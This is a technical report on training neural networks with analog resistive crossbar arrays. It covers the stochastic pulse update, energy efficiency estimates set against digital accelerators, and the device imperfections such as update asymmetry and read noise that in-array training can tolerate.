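# Training neural networks on analog resistive crossbars: possible savings and the device limits on accuracy

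## How does a resistive crossbar carry out the steps of neural-network training?

A resistive crossbar is a grid of wires with a programmable resistive device at each crossing. Each device has a conductance, a measure of how easily current passes through it, and together the conductances represent a matrix. Applying voltages to one set of wires produces currents in the other set that give the product of that matrix and the voltages. Rasch, Carta and colleagues (2023), in *Fast offset corrected in-memory training*, trace the idea to work by Steinbuch in 1961. Engineers have come back to it because matrix-vector products make up most of the computation in a neural network. A crossbar computes with the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) where they are stored, whereas a conventional processor fetches them from memory whenever it needs them. This traffic can take more time and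 energy than the arithmetic, as Karfakis and Gupta (2026) point out in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*.

Most crossbar chips so far perform inference, which means they run networks already trained on ordinary hardware. Training, the search for a network's weights, typically takes orders of magnitude more computation, so Rasch and colleagues see a greater need to accelerate it. Training is also harder to do on a crossbar. An inference chip can keep the same conductances for a long time, but training repeatedly changes every weight by a tiny amount, and each change physically alters a small piece of material. "Analog in-memory training" refers to schemes that run at least the forward and backward matrix products on crossbars while the weights change.

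### Three matrix operations per layer

A neural network is a stack of layers. A linear layer takes a vector of inputs, multiplies it by a weight matrix, and sends the result through a simple nonlinear function to the next layer. Backpropagation, the standard training method, compares the final output with the correct answer and then works from the last layer to the first, finding out how much each intermediate value contributed to the mistake. Gokmen, Onen and Haensch (2017), in *Training Deep Convolutional Neural Networks with Resistive Cross-Point Devices*, write the work of a single layer as

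$$\text{forward: } y = Wx, \qquad \text{backward: } z = W^{T}\delta, \qquad \text{update: } W \leftarrow W + \eta\,\delta x^{T}.$$

Here $x$ is the input vector and $\delta$ is the error at the layer's outputs, with its sign chosen so that adding the update reduces the error. $W^T$ is the transpose of the weight matrix, with rows and columns swapped, and the learning rate $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the weight changes. Multiplying the vector $z$ by the slope of the nonlinear function gives the error for the layer below. The outer product $\delta x^T$ is a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\delta_i$ times $x_j$, and it is the weight gradient for one training example.

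A layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to follow the numbers:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ -0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The forward product runs along the rows of $W$ and gives 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.26 for the first output and 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.14 for the second. The backward product runs down the columns and gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−0.1) = 0.24 and −0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (−0.1) = −0.14. With a learning rate of 0.01, the update adds 0.003 to the top-left weight (0.01 × 0.5 × 0.6) and 0.001 to the top-right weight, and subtracts 0.0006 from the bottom-left weight and 0.0002 from the bottom-right weight.

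All three operations involve every weight. For a layer with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs, a digital processor therefore does $n^2$ multiplications for each operation, or nearly 17 million when $n$ = 4,096.

### Two products from one array

The current through a device equals its conductance times the voltage across it (Ohm's law), and currents that flow into a shared wire add together (Kirchhoff's current law). When input voltages are applied to the columns, each row wire therefore collects the sum of conductance times voltage over all its devices, which is one entry of $Wx$. All rows do this at the same time.

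Conductances cannot be negative, but about half of a network's weights usually are, so designers represent each weight as the difference between two conductances. Gokmen and Vlasov (2016), in *Acceleration of Deep Neural Network Training with Resistive Cross-Point Devices*, use two identical arrays and subtract the conductances of devices in matching positions. Bhatt, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Software-Level Accuracy Using Stochastic Computing With Charge-Trap-Flash Based Weight Matrix*, do the same with pairs of flash-memory cells. In their simulations, a pulse that raises the conductance of one cell increases the weight, and a pulse that raises the conductance of the other decreases it. Many training schemes instead keep the second array fixed as a reference and change only the main one. Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Analog Training Scale*, write the weights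 in this arrangement as $W = s(\widehat{W} - \widehat{W}^{\diamond})$, where $\widehat{W}$ is the main array, $\widehat{W}^{\diamond}$ the reference and $s$ a scale factor.

To put the small example onto hardware, let every reference device have a conductance of 1 microsiemens and let one microsiemens of difference stand for a weight of 1. The main array then holds

$$\widehat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0.8 \\ 1.1 & 1.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

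With 0.6 volts on the first column and 0.2 volts on the second, the first row carries 1.5 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.06 microamperes and the second carries 0.94. Each reference row carries 0.80 microamperes. Subtracting this from each row's current leaves 0.26 and 0.14 microamperes, the same numbers as before.

For the backward product the voltages go onto the rows instead, 0.5 and −0.1 volts, and the circuit reads the columns. They carry 0.64 and 0.26 microamperes against 0.40 in the reference, which leaves 0.24 and −0.14. Nobody had to copy or rearrange the matrix to get its transpose. (Gokmen and Vlasov label the wires the other way round, with inputs on the rows; nothing depends on it.)

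Separate circuits outside the array, usually digital, compute the nonlinear function and its slope. The chip must also store each layer's inputs at the edge of the array until the error comes back, because the update needs both the inputs and the error (Le Gallo, Lammie and colleagues, 2023, *Using the IBM Analog In-Memory Hardware Acceleration Kit for Neural Network Training*).

### An update made of coincidences

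The two products need only $n$ voltages in and $n$ currents out. The update is harder because it must make $n^2$ separate changes, each of a different size. A digital processor can compute these changes, but this again requires $n^2$ multiplications per example, and Rasch and colleagues observe that this step would limit the overall speedup. Gokmen and Vlasov proposed an in-array update, in which each device does its own multiplication approximately, by a random process.

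The weight update lasts for a fixed number of time slots, say ten. In each slot, the circuit at the end of each column sends a pulse with a probability proportional to that column's input, and the circuit at the end of each row sends one with a probability proportional to that row's error. Each pulse has only half the voltage needed to change a device. Column and row pulses have opposite polarity, so when two arrive at a device together, it receives the full voltage and its conductance changes by one small step. The probability that they coincide is the product of the two pulse probabilities, which provides the multiplication of input and error that the update requires.

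Take the top-left weight of the example, with an input of 0.6 and an error of 0.5. In each slot the chance of a coincidence is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so ten slots give 3 coincidences on average, with a standard deviation of √(10 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 1.45. The count comes out at exactly 3 only 27% of the time, and in about one update out of 35 the weight does not move at all. If one coincidence changes the weight by 0.001, the average change is 0.003, just what the exact rule required. In general

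$$\mathbb{E}(\Delta w_{ij}) = BL\;\Delta w_{\min}\;C^2\,x_j\,\delta_i,$$

where $BL$ is the number of slots, $\Delta w_{\min}$ the average change per coincidence, and $C$ a gain that converts inputs and errors into probabilities. The product $BL\,\Delta w_{\min}\,C^2$ acts as the learning rate. With ten slots, steps of 0.001 and a gain of 1, it is 0.01.

A single update made this way has a typical error of about half its intended size. The errors have no preferred direction, so they tend to cancel over many updates. A hundred repeats of the same update would give 300 coincidences on average, with a standard deviation of about 14.5, or under 5% of the average. Gokmen and Vlasov checked by simulation that this is accurate enough for learning. They trained a network with layers of 784, 256, 128 and 10 neurons on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and changed the weights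 after every image. With exact multiplication, the network reached a test error of 2.0% after 30 passes through the data. Ten pulse slots were enough to give results they could not distinguish from this.

The scheme works only if a half-voltage pulse has almost no effect on a device. In the example, about five of the ten slots contain a lone pulse from one side. If a device responded in proportion to voltage, each lone pulse would move it by half a step, and the total would average 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 steps. This is the average of the two pulse counts, (6 + 5)/2, so a linear device would add the input and the error, whereas training needs their product. In Gokmen and Vlasov's simulations, training with a linear response failed to converge, but it reached acceptable accuracy once a half-voltage pulse had less than a tenth of the full effect. Real devices can meet this condition, at least on a small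 scale. *Update Disturbance‐Resilient Analog ReRAM Crossbar Arrays for In‐Memory Deep Learning Accelerators* reports that hundreds of half-voltage pulses left the conductances undisturbed in a 5 × 5 array of resistive-memory devices.

Weights must be able to increase and decrease, so the update has two phases with opposite pulse polarity. Gokmen and Vlasov assume one-nanosecond pulses, so the two phases, with ten slots each, take 20 nanoseconds in total. The update takes the same time for a 2 × 2 array as for a 4,096 × 4,096 array because all the crossings work in parallel.

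The time stays constant only up to a certain array size, because the resistance and capacitance of a long wire smear out short pulses. Gokmen and Vlasov calculated a maximum of 4,096 wires a side, allowing a delay of at most a tenth of the pulse width. A bigger weight matrix needs several arrays. The constant time also applies to only one pair of vectors, and some layers use the same weights many times on a single example. In the convolutional network of Gokmen and colleagues, which slides small filters across an image, the first layer receives 576 updates per image, one after another.

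The number of slots need not be ten. Gokmen and colleagues varied it and the gain while holding the learning rate and step size fixed. With only one slot, the gain has to rise to about 3.16, at which point an input of 0.6 and an error of 0.5 both send a pulse with certainty. The weight then always changes by one step of 0.001, instead of the 0.003 that the learning rule prescribes. Their convolutional network nevertheless did better with one slot than with ten, reaching a test error of about 1.3% against 1.7%, a result they call counterintuitive.

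Rasch and colleagues adjust the number of slots at every update according to the largest input and the largest error. If those are 1 and 0.5, the rule gives five slots, with the gains set so that the largest values produce a pulse in every slot. An input of 0.6 and an error of 0.5 then still give 3 coincidences on average, but with a standard deviation of only 1.10. The update is faster and less noisy, but it requires finding the two maxima digitally.

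### Converters, tiles and devices

The rest of a computer is digital, so every crossbar needs converters at its edges. A digital-to-analog converter (DAC) turns an input number into a voltage or a pulse of a certain length, and an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) turns an output current back into a number. Both converters round values and clip those outside their range. Wu and colleagues model each converter as a range from $-C$ to $C$ with equally spaced marks. A value inside the range is rounded to the nearest mark, and a value outside is clipped to the nearest end of the range. With a range from −1 to 1 and marks 0.1 apart, the outputs 0.26 and 0.14 from the example would become 0.3 and 0.1, and an output of 1.3 would become 1.

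A tile is one crossbar together with the circuits that drive it and read it. When a weight matrix is too large for one tile, the designer splits it over several. Each tile's ADCs round its partial results before digital logic adds them up. Tile size varies between studies. Gokmen and Vlasov assume 4,096 devices on a side, while Le Gallo and colleagues give 512 × 512 as an example in their tutorial for AIHWKit, IBM's open simulator of neural networks on analog crossbars. Wu and colleagues also use AIHWKit to test accuracy, but it is one of several simulators, and Le Gallo and colleagues note that the field lacks a standard.

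The write granularity, $\Delta w_{\min}$, is the average weight change that one pulse causes. Dividing the weight range by the granularity gives the number of conductance states, which is how many steps a device takes from one end of its range to the other. For example, a range from −1 to 1 and a granularity of 0.001 give 2,000 states. These states are not fixed levels, and the device can stop anywhere between them. Devices on the same chip differ from one another (device variation), and a single device's response varies from pulse to pulse (cycle variation).

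The step size also varies across the device's range. In a model that Rasch and colleagues use for resistive memory, an upward pulse changes a weight $w$ by $\Delta w_{\min}(1-w)$ and a downward pulse changes it by $\Delta w_{\min}(1+w)$, so the steps shrink as the device nears the limit it is moving toward. At a weight of 0.5, a downward pulse has three times the effect of an upward one. This difference, called the update asymmetry, can pull weights away from the values that training should produce. In this model, the two steps are equal at a weight of zero. The conductance at which they are equal is called the symmetric point.

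Each real device has its own symmetric point, and engineers commonly set the reference array to it so that a weight of zero falls where upward and downward pulses balance. They can find this point by alternating upward and downward pulses until the conductance stops drifting. In *Dynamic Symmetric Point Tracking*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a resistive-memory array with a granularity of 0.001 and needed more than 2,000 pulses to estimate the average symmetric point to within 1%. They also proved that devices with finer granularity need more pulses.

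Three device families recur in the literature:

- Phase-change memory (PCM) stores a weight in the proportions of a material's conductive crystalline phase and its resistive amorphous phase, and its conductance rises gradually but falls abruptly.
- Resistive memory (ReRAM) grows and dissolves a conducting filament inside an insulator, with intermediate conductances that depend on the filament's width or composition.
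- Electrochemical memory (ECRAM) has a third terminal, a gate, whose voltage drives ions into or out of a channel and so changes how well the channel conducts.

### Training on a crossbar and training for one

"Analog training" can mean training on the crossbar itself or training a model digitally to run on an analog chip. Much published work concerns the second, called hardware-aware training, in which software simulates the chip's imperfections during training so that the finished model tolerates them. AIHWKit has separate configurations for the two, and Le Gallo and colleagues also describe a mixed scheme in which only the weight gradient is computed digitally.

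| Scheme | Forward product | Backward product | Weight update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with in-array updates | crossbar | crossbar | coinciding pulses on the crossbar |
| Digital-gradient training | crossbar | crossbar | computed digitally, then written as pulses |
| Hardware-aware training for analog inference | digital, with simulated analog errors | digital | digital |

Only the schemes in the top two rows can save anything on the matrix operations of training itself. Hardware-aware training adds computation. In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) started from two language models that had already been pretrained digitally, Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B. They added random noise to the weights in each forward pass and trained the noisy copy to imitate the original on text that the original had generated. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 to 3% of the largest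 weight in each channel worked best. Accuracy kept improving as they increased the generated text from 1 billion to 20 billion tokens (word fragments). Even 20 billion tokens is less than 1% of the models' pretraining data, so the extra training is proportionally small. Li (2026) warns that for large transformers, the type of network behind current language models, simulating the analog hardware during training often exceeds the memory of a graphics processor and requires a prohibitive amount of computation.

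The extra training may be avoidable. Karfakis and Gupta rewrite each layer of a pretrained model in a mathematically equivalent form that suffers less from analog errors, which requires no further training. In their simulation of ReRAM arrays with 6-bit ADCs, this raised the accuracy of the language model Phi-4 from 27.0% to 72.2%, within 2.2 points of its digital score. The weights still come from pretraining on digital processors, so the crossbar saves energy only when the model is used.

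## How much energy and time could crossbars save on the matrix operations?

Estimates of the saving go back to a 2016 energy budget by Gokmen and Vlasov, both at IBM, for a hypothetical tile. The usual measure is TOPS/W, or trillions of operations per second per watt, which equals trillions of operations per joule. A multiplication and an addition count as two operations.

### The 2016 tile

The tile has two stacked arrays of 4,096 × 4,096 devices, with an average resistance of 24 megaohms per device. A forward or backward product takes 80 nanoseconds. In that time the tile does 4,096² multiplications and as many additions, about 33.6 million operations, which comes to 419 trillion per second. The power budget is short:

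| Part of the tile | Power |
|---|---|
| 4,096 ADCs, 9 bits each | 1.0 W |
| Amplifiers and pulse generators | 0.7 W |
| The two arrays | 0.28 W |
| Total | about 2 W |

Dividing 419 TOPS by 2 watts gives 210 TOPS/W, or 4.8 femtojoules per operation (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). The in-array update uses even less energy per operation. It changes all 16.8 million weights in 20 nanoseconds, which at 2 watts is 419 trillion weight changes per joule.

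Ohm's law gives the arrays' 0.28 watts, for 33.6 million devices at 1 volt, each active about a fifth of the time. The 1 watt for the ADCs is based on the best published designs of the day, at 0.24 milliwatts each. The remaining 0.7 watts is an allowance. The devices that do the multiplying therefore use about a seventh of the power, and the ADCs use half.

Giving every column its own ADC would also take up too much room, 104 square millimeters compared with 2.68 for the arrays. Gokmen and Vlasov therefore let 64 columns share each ADC and run it 64 times faster. They assume that the total power stays the same, and half of the budget depends on that assumption.

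### Why the array has to be large, and why it cannot be larger

The number of converters grows with the side of the array, while the number of multiplications grows with its square, so a bigger array does more arithmetic per conversion. If the 2016 tile shrank to 512 × 512 and kept the same converters and amplifiers, its power would fall to about 0.22 watts and its throughput to 6.6 TOPS, so its efficiency would drop from 210 to about 30 TOPS/W.

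Wire delay limits a crossbar to 4,096 devices a side. A wire spanning that many devices is 1.64 millimeters long, with a resistance of about 590 ohms and a capacitance of about 330 femtofarads, which delay a signal by roughly 0.1 nanoseconds. Doubling the length doubles both the resistance and the capacitance, so the delay quadruples.

The other constraint is the voltage lost along each wire, which carries current from thousands of devices. Gokmen and Vlasov accept a loss of 10%, which leads to their figure of 24 megaohms for device resistance. The loss grows with the square of the array's side and shrinks as device resistance rises. With a hundredth of that resistance, 240 kiloohms, the array could be only about 410 devices on a side.

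Real devices have fallen far short of the requirement. A 24-megaohm device draws about 0.04 microamperes at 1 volt, but in *Multiscale Co-Design Analysis of Energy, Latency, Area, and Accuracy*, Marinella, Agarwal and colleagues (2017) mention an experimental ReRAM crossbar with currents of around 10 microamperes. They consider such currents prohibitive for arrays large enough to compete with digital circuits.

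### From a tile to a chip

Every product leaves 4,096 numbers that still have to go through a nonlinear function. Keeping one tile busy takes about 51 billion digital operations per second, and Gokmen and Vlasov worked out three ways to provide them:

- One core of an IBM Power8 processor can serve one tile, but it uses 20 watts, ten times as much as the tile itself. A 250-watt chip has room for 12 such pairs, which gives 20 TOPS/W.
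- Graphics-processor cores of the time do the same work for about 3 watts per tile. Fifty tiles then fit into 250 watts, and the chip reaches 84 TOPS/W.
- A chip with 100 tiles and a single processor core can hold 1.7 billion weights but run only one tile at a time. It uses 22 watts, 20 of them for the core and the communication, and reaches 19 TOPS/W.

Limited communication bandwidth could lower these figures further. With 5-bit inputs and 9-bit outputs, each busy tile exchanges about 90 gigabytes per second with the rest of the chip. Fifty busy tiles would exchange about 4.5 terabytes per second, but the on-chip bus that Gokmen and Vlasov cite carries only 3. They acknowledge that bandwidth might be a challenge at 50 to 100 tiles.

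### Where the saving comes from

Most of the crossbar's energy advantage over digital memory comes from charging wires fewer times. *Energy Scaling Advantages of Resistive Memory Crossbar Based Computation* (Agarwal, Quach and colleagues, 2016) compares a crossbar with SRAM, the fast memory on processor chips. To multiply a vector by an $N \times N$ matrix, a digital circuit reads the SRAM one row at a time, and each read charges all $N$ column wires, for a total of $N^2$ wire charges. The crossbar charges each of its $N$ rows and $N$ columns once, for a total of $2N$. With $N$ = 1,000, the crossbar needs two thousand wire charges and the SRAM needs a million. The same argument holds for writing if one update changes all the weights at once.

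Thermal noise puts a floor under the energy of an analog read. For one column, Agarwal and colleagues derive

$$E = 4k_BT\;\mathrm{SNR}^2\;\frac{N^2}{\alpha^2},$$

where $k_BT$ is the thermal energy, SNR the required ratio of signal to noise, and $\alpha$ the smallest signal that matters, measured in units of one device's current. If the circuit must notice a change in a single device, $\alpha$ is 1 and the energy grows as $N^2$. That would be digital accuracy, and it is expensive. If all weights and inputs are positive and a fixed relative precision is enough, $\alpha$ equals $N$ and the size of the array cancels out. Neural networks have weights of both signs, whose contributions partly cancel. In that case $\alpha$ is about $\sqrt{N}$ and the energy grows in proportion to $N$. For 1,000 devices and a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, this gives about 0.17 picojoules per column at room temperature.

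A practical circuit uses far more energy, as a design by Marinella and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories shows. They used a commercial 14/16-nanometer design kit to lay out a 1,024 × 1,024 ReRAM tile with 8-bit inputs and outputs. They also designed two digital blocks for the same job, one that stores the weights in SRAM and one that stores them in single-bit ReRAM cells. The table compares the three designs over one training cycle, with one input vector and one error vector.

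| | Analog ReRAM | Digital ReRAM | SRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward product | 12.8 nJ | 2,140 nJ | 2,850 nJ |
| Backward product | 12.8 nJ | 2,140 nJ | 4,855 nJ |
| Update | 2.2 nJ | 3,250 nJ | 4,300 nJ |
| Total energy | 28 nJ | 7,520 nJ | 12,010 nJ |
| Total time | 1.28 µs | 692 µs | 44 µs |
| Area | 0.075 mm² | 0.137 mm² | 0.836 mm² |

The analog tile uses 270 times less energy than the digital ReRAM block and is 540 times faster. Compared with the SRAM block, it uses 430 times less energy and is 34 times faster. Its forward product works out at 164 TOPS/W, not far from the 210 TOPS/W that Gokmen and Vlasov reached with a larger array and different circuits.

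Of the SRAM block's 12,010 nanojoules, the arithmetic takes 4,500, moving data across the block takes about 4,260, and reading and writing the memory takes about 3,250. Data movement and memory access together use more energy than the arithmetic, but the arithmetic alone still uses 160 times the energy of the analog block. The backward product reads the matrix by columns, which takes eight times as many accesses because SRAM stores it row by row.

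On the analog side, the array itself uses just 0.36 nanojoules in a forward product, about 800 times less than the SRAM needs to read out the same weights. That is roughly the advantage Agarwal and colleagues predict. Then the ADCs add 9.4 nanojoules and the circuits that collect the current add 2.8, so the advantage for the complete forward product is only about 220. The ADCs spend 9.2 picojoules per column, some fifty times the thermal-noise floor calculated above. (Their energy rises steeply with resolution, so designs with coarser outputs look much better.)

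Some of these ratios depend heavily on which digital design the crossbar is compared with. The SRAM block has 256 multipliers, so it needs 4 microseconds for a million multiplications however fast its memory is, and a block with more multipliers would be faster. It also fetches the whole matrix for every vector. Digital processors normally train on batches of examples and use each weight many times per fetch, which saves much of the energy and time spent on memory access but none of that spent on arithmetic. Marinella and colleagues assume analog devices with a resistance of 100 megaohms, a value they took from the literature because their own devices did not reach it. They also point out that the savings apply only to the three matrix operations and that someone would still have to design the full accelerator.

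Digital chips in 2017 used about 1 picojoule per 8-bit operation, or 1 TOPS/W. Marinella and colleagues expected this efficiency to improve tenfold during the five to ten years it would take to develop an analog accelerator. A new device technology would need another tenfold improvement to justify the effort, so they set a target of 100 TOPS/W.

### What analog chips have achieved

Published efficiencies of real analog chips vary widely, in large part because the chips compute at different precisions. *A Reconfigurable Computing In-Memory Macro with Charge-sharing-based Weighted Accumulator* (2026) lists five measured designs from 2023 to 2025 that range from 1.2 to 259 TOPS/W. Most of them add up electric charge instead of currents through resistive devices. The paper's own circuit, simulated from its layout, reaches 8.4 TOPS/W with 7-bit inputs, 4-bit weights and 7-bit outputs, and 1,023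 TOPS/W with 1-bit inputs, 2-bit weights and 1-bit outputs. These two figures count operations equally, although each operation at the lower precision involves much less work.

One of the measured designs, a 14-nanometer chip, achieves 22.6 TOPS/W with 8-bit weights but only 1-bit inputs. Feeding it an 8-bit input one bit at a time would take eight passes and reduce its efficiency to about 2.8 TOPS/W.

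*IMC-CLINIC* (2026) makes a similar conversion for an analog chip based on SRAM, with a reported efficiency of 8,161 TOPS/W for 1-bit operations. An 8-bit multiplication contains 8 × 8 = 64 one-bit products, so the 8-bit equivalent is 127.5 TOPS/W. This is about 25 times the 5.13 TOPS/W of a digital 8-bit multiplier, also in 28-nanometer technology. Both figures are slightly generous, because the analog one leaves out the additions that combine the 64 partial results and the digital one is for a bare multiplier without any memory.

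There are fewer resistive chips. In July 2026 the memory maker SK hynix, the start-up TetraMem and the University of Southern California presented a 65-nanometer ReRAM chip for small devices. Sina's *65nm做AI芯片能效远超A100！SK海力士这次玩大了* (2026) reports an efficiency of 21.3 TOPS/W at 100 megahertz. *SK hynix and TetraMem collaborate on experimental chip to bolster energy efficiency* (Shilov, 2026) calls this promising but notes that the developers failed to demonstrate the chip's full potential. TetraMem has since finished designing a 12-nanometer successor for up to 64 million 4-bit weights. *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (Peddie, 2026) reports a target efficiency of 50 to 80 TOPS/W for the new chip.

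*In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites two more analog chips, at 30 and more than 210 TOPS/W, to make the case for analog training. But these efficiencies, like nearly all published ones, are for the kind of matrix products used in inference and do not include the energy of changing the weights.

### Digital accelerators since 2016

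Gokmen and Vlasov estimate that their tile is about five orders of magnitude more energy-efficient than the processors of 2016. That matches a comparison with the Power8 processor, which achieves 0.0027 TOPS/W. Compared with Nvidia's Tesla K40, a graphics processor that achieves 0.0178 TOPS/W, the ratio is about 12,000, or four orders of magnitude. The K40 is the fairer comparison because people used graphics processors for training.

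Digital chips have improved a great deal since then, mainly by calculating with fewer bits. The FP8 and FP4 formats store numbers in 8 and 4 bits. Makers often advertise "sparse" performance, which counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. The table uses the lower "dense" figures and divides them by the stated power. The figures for Rubin, the newest generation, come from NVIDIA's specifications for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 chips. The server figures come from datasheets by NVIDIA (2026) and NVIDIA (2025), and the single-chip figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*.

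| Accelerator | Power counted | Dense FP8, TOPS/W | Dense FP4, TOPS/W |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | one chip, 1.2 kW | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| B200 | server with 8 chips, 14.3 kW | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| B300 | one chip, 1.4 kW | – | 10.7 |
| B300 | server with 8 chips, 14.5 kW | – | 7.4 |
| Rubin | whole site, 100 MW | 7 | 14 |

Marinella and colleagues had expected about 10 TOPS/W by now, so they were close. Setting the 2016 estimates against the K40 and against Rubin shows how far the gap has narrowed:

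| 2016 analog estimate | Advantage over K40 | Over Rubin, FP8 | Over Rubin, FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tile, 210 TOPS/W | 11,800× | 30× | 15× |
| Chip with graphics cores, 84 TOPS/W | 4,700× | 12× | 6× |
| Chip with processor cores, 20 TOPS/W | 1,100× | 3× | 1.4× |

Digital hardware has gained a factor of about 400 at FP8 and 800 at FP4. This has cut the tile's advantage from four orders of magnitude, or nearly five against the Power8, to between one and one and a half. Most of the gain came from short number formats and circuits dedicated to matrix products. In the 32-bit format used for the K40 figure, a Rubin site reaches 0.052 TOPS/W, only three times as much as the K40. A crossbar with 5-bit inputs and 9-bit outputs is unsuited to 32-bit work, so FP8 and FP4 are the fairer comparison. The tile's advantage would have been smaller in 2016 too if such chips had existed.

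The table somewhat understates the efficiency of the analog chips because their figures are based on old digital parts. If the chip with 50 tiles used Rubin's 32-bit circuits for the nonlinear functions, each tile would need about 1 watt of digital support instead of 3, and the efficiency would rise from 84 to about 140 TOPS/W. That is 20 times Rubin's efficiency at FP8 and 10 times its efficiency at FP4. Better converters would also help. However, the Rubin figures include all power used at the site, while the analog figures leave out external memory and the network between chips.

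Crossbars have lost almost all of their speed advantage. The 50-tile chip would do 21,000 trillion operations per second, nearly 5,000 times as many as a K40, but a single Rubin chip does 17,500 trillion at FP8 and 35,000 trillion at FP4. The Rubin chip uses roughly ten times as much power as the analog chip, counting its share of the site's power, so an analog machine could still be faster within a fixed power budget, but only by using more chips.

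### Peak and delivered efficiency

These are all peak figures, which assume that the hardware does useful arithmetic all the time. If a digital processor keeps its multipliers busy 40% of the time but draws nearly full power throughout, 7 TOPS/W becomes 2.8. Counting the other components in a server full of B200 chips lowers the FP4 figure from 8.3 TOPS/W for a single chip to 5.0 for the server.

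Crossbars also lose efficiency when a layer does not fill the tile. The first layer of Gokmen and Vlasov's digit-recognition network has 784 inputs and 256 outputs and would occupy 1.2% of a 4,096 × 4,096 tile. If the whole tile stayed on, the efficiency would be 2.5 TOPS/W instead of 210. Switching off the unused converters and amplifiers would raise it only to about 46 TOPS/W, because each remaining conversion would cover 784 multiplications instead of 4,096. Larger layers lose less efficiency. A digital processor has a similar problem with small matrices, but it can combine many examples into one bigger product, while a crossbar takes its vectors one by one.

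Even the peak efficiency figures for analog training still come from design studies. Wu and colleagues simulated digital-gradient training of language models with up to 123.6 million weights. They assumed 16-bit DACs and 9-bit ADCs but did not model the energy, area or delay of these converters, so they do not claim a verified efficiency advantage.

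## Which device imperfections can training with in-array updates tolerate?

Training with in-array updates still works when the devices behave very randomly, but it works less well when they are even slightly biased in one direction. Gokmen and Vlasov found this in 2016 by simulating devices with one imperfection at a time and increasing it until the network learned noticeably worse.

### The 2016 tests

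Gokmen and Vlasov used the same MNIST network and training procedure as in their test of pulse slots, with one image per update. The network has about 235,000 weights, and its test error with exact arithmetic is 2.0%. They accepted an imperfection if it raised the test error by no more than 0.3 percentage points, or 30 extra mistakes on the 10,000 test images. Each update had ten pulse slots, and the write granularity was 0.001 except when they tested granularity.

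| Imperfection | Limit for 0.3 points of extra error |
|---|---|
| Write granularity | at most 0.01 |
| Weight range | at least −0.3 to 0.3, or 600 states |
| Cycle variation in step size | 150% |
| Device variation in step size | 110% |
| Device variation in the ends of the weight range | 80% |
| Imbalance of upward and downward steps, the same in all devices | 5% |
| Device variation in the ratio of upward to downward steps | 6% |
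| Read noise in both products | 10% |
| Read noise in the forward product only | 60% |
| Read noise in the backward product only | 10% |

The variations are standard deviations, as a percentage of the mean. An imbalance of 5% means that each step lies within 5% of the average of the two, for example 0.00105 upward and 0.00095 downward. Read noise is a random number added to every output of a matrix-vector product, and 10% stands for a standard deviation of 0.1. (For scale, raising the input of one of the network's hidden neurons from 0 to 1 raises its output from 0.50 to 0.73.)

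The limits on randomness are loose. At a cycle variation of 150%, a quarter of all pulses move the weight the wrong way. At a device variation of 110%, about 18% of the devices move the wrong way throughout training, but the network still learns. When the ends of the weight range vary by 80%, about one device in ten cannot hold a positive weight, and about as many cannot hold a negative one. About 4% have an upper limit below their lower limit, and the simulation treats these as stuck.

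Training can also tolerate step sizes that depend on the weight. When Gokmen and Vlasov let the step size vary by a factor of about ten across the weight range, accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the baseline, provided that the upward and downward steps matched at every weight.

The figure of 600 states is less certain than the other limits. It is the smallest acceptable range, 0.6, divided by 0.001, the granularity that happened to be used in that test. In the separate test of granularity, steps ten times as large were acceptable. Either way, real ReRAM often has far fewer states. The devices in *Update Disturbance‐Resilient Analog ReRAM Crossbar Arrays for In‐Memory Deep Learning Accelerators* average 27. Li and colleagues therefore use several tiles to represent one weight matrix.

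### Why randomness averages out and bias does not

When a weight is already at its best value, training sends it as many upward pulses as downward ones. If its device has balanced steps of 0.001 and a cycle variation of 150%, each pulse has a random error of about 0.0015, and the errors of $n$ pulses add up to about $0.0015\sqrt{n}$. If the device instead has no randomness but an imbalance of 5%, each pair of upward and downward pulses raises the weight by 0.00105 − 0.00095 = 0.0001, so $n$ pulses raise it by $0.00005\,n$.

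| Pulses | Random error at 150% cycle variation | Shift at 5% imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.5 | 50 |

The imbalance causes a smaller error than the random variation at first, but a larger one after 900 pulses. In practice, neither error would grow this much, because training updates bring a weight back when it moves away from its best value. Random errors don't steadily counteract these updates, but an imbalance does so at every pulse. The weight therefore settles where the two effects cancel, which is generally not at its best value.

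Training can tolerate differences in step size between devices, even though they are fixed at manufacture and never average out. A device whose steps are twice as large in both directions has twice the learning rate, but equal numbers of upward and downward pulses still cancel.

An imbalance that all devices share is fairly easy to repair by changing the voltage or the number of pulses in one of the two update phases. Differences in imbalance between devices are harder. The circuits could correct them only by addressing the devices one after another, which would give up the parallel update. So the 6% limit is the difficult one for manufacturers. (Gokmen and Vlasov also saw training fluctuate strongly when the shared imbalance went one way but not the other. The fluctuations remained when they replaced the random pulses with exact multiplication, and they could not explain them.)

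### Several imperfections at once

Real devices have several imperfections at once. When Gokmen and Vlasov set the variations, the imbalance and the read noise to their limits together, the test error rose to 5.0%, 3.0 points above the error with exact arithmetic. Cycle variation and the device variations in step size and range together accounted for 0.9 points, the sum of their individual penalties of 0.3 points each. If all six imperfections acted independently, they would add 1.8 points at their limits, so some of them must make each other worse.

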